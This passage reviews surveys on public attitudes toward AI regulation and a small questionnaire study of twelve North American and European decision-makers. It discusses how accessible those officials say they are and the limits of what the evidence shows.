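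GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reviews earlier surveys and similarly finds that people support regulation and international governance of AI but have only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do this well. A new institution could therefore win public support. But the surveys don't show that people would pay higher prices, accept slower medical progress or change their vote to get one, because none of them made respondents weigh these trade-offs.

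### What twelve decision-makers reported

Surveys of the public can't show whether the people in charge would listen. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to 12 decision-makers, including a senator, a rabbi and a public servant who works on AI policy. All 12 worked in North America or Europe, and the findings are not presented as representing anyone else.

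Almost everyone who answered the question said that outsiders could contact them, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside their own institution. The public servant claimed to be accessible to the general public but asked the researchers to hide any identifying details. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but their answers suggest that officials may think they are easier to reach than they are. A larger study could test this by comparing officials' claims about their accessibility with their diaries.
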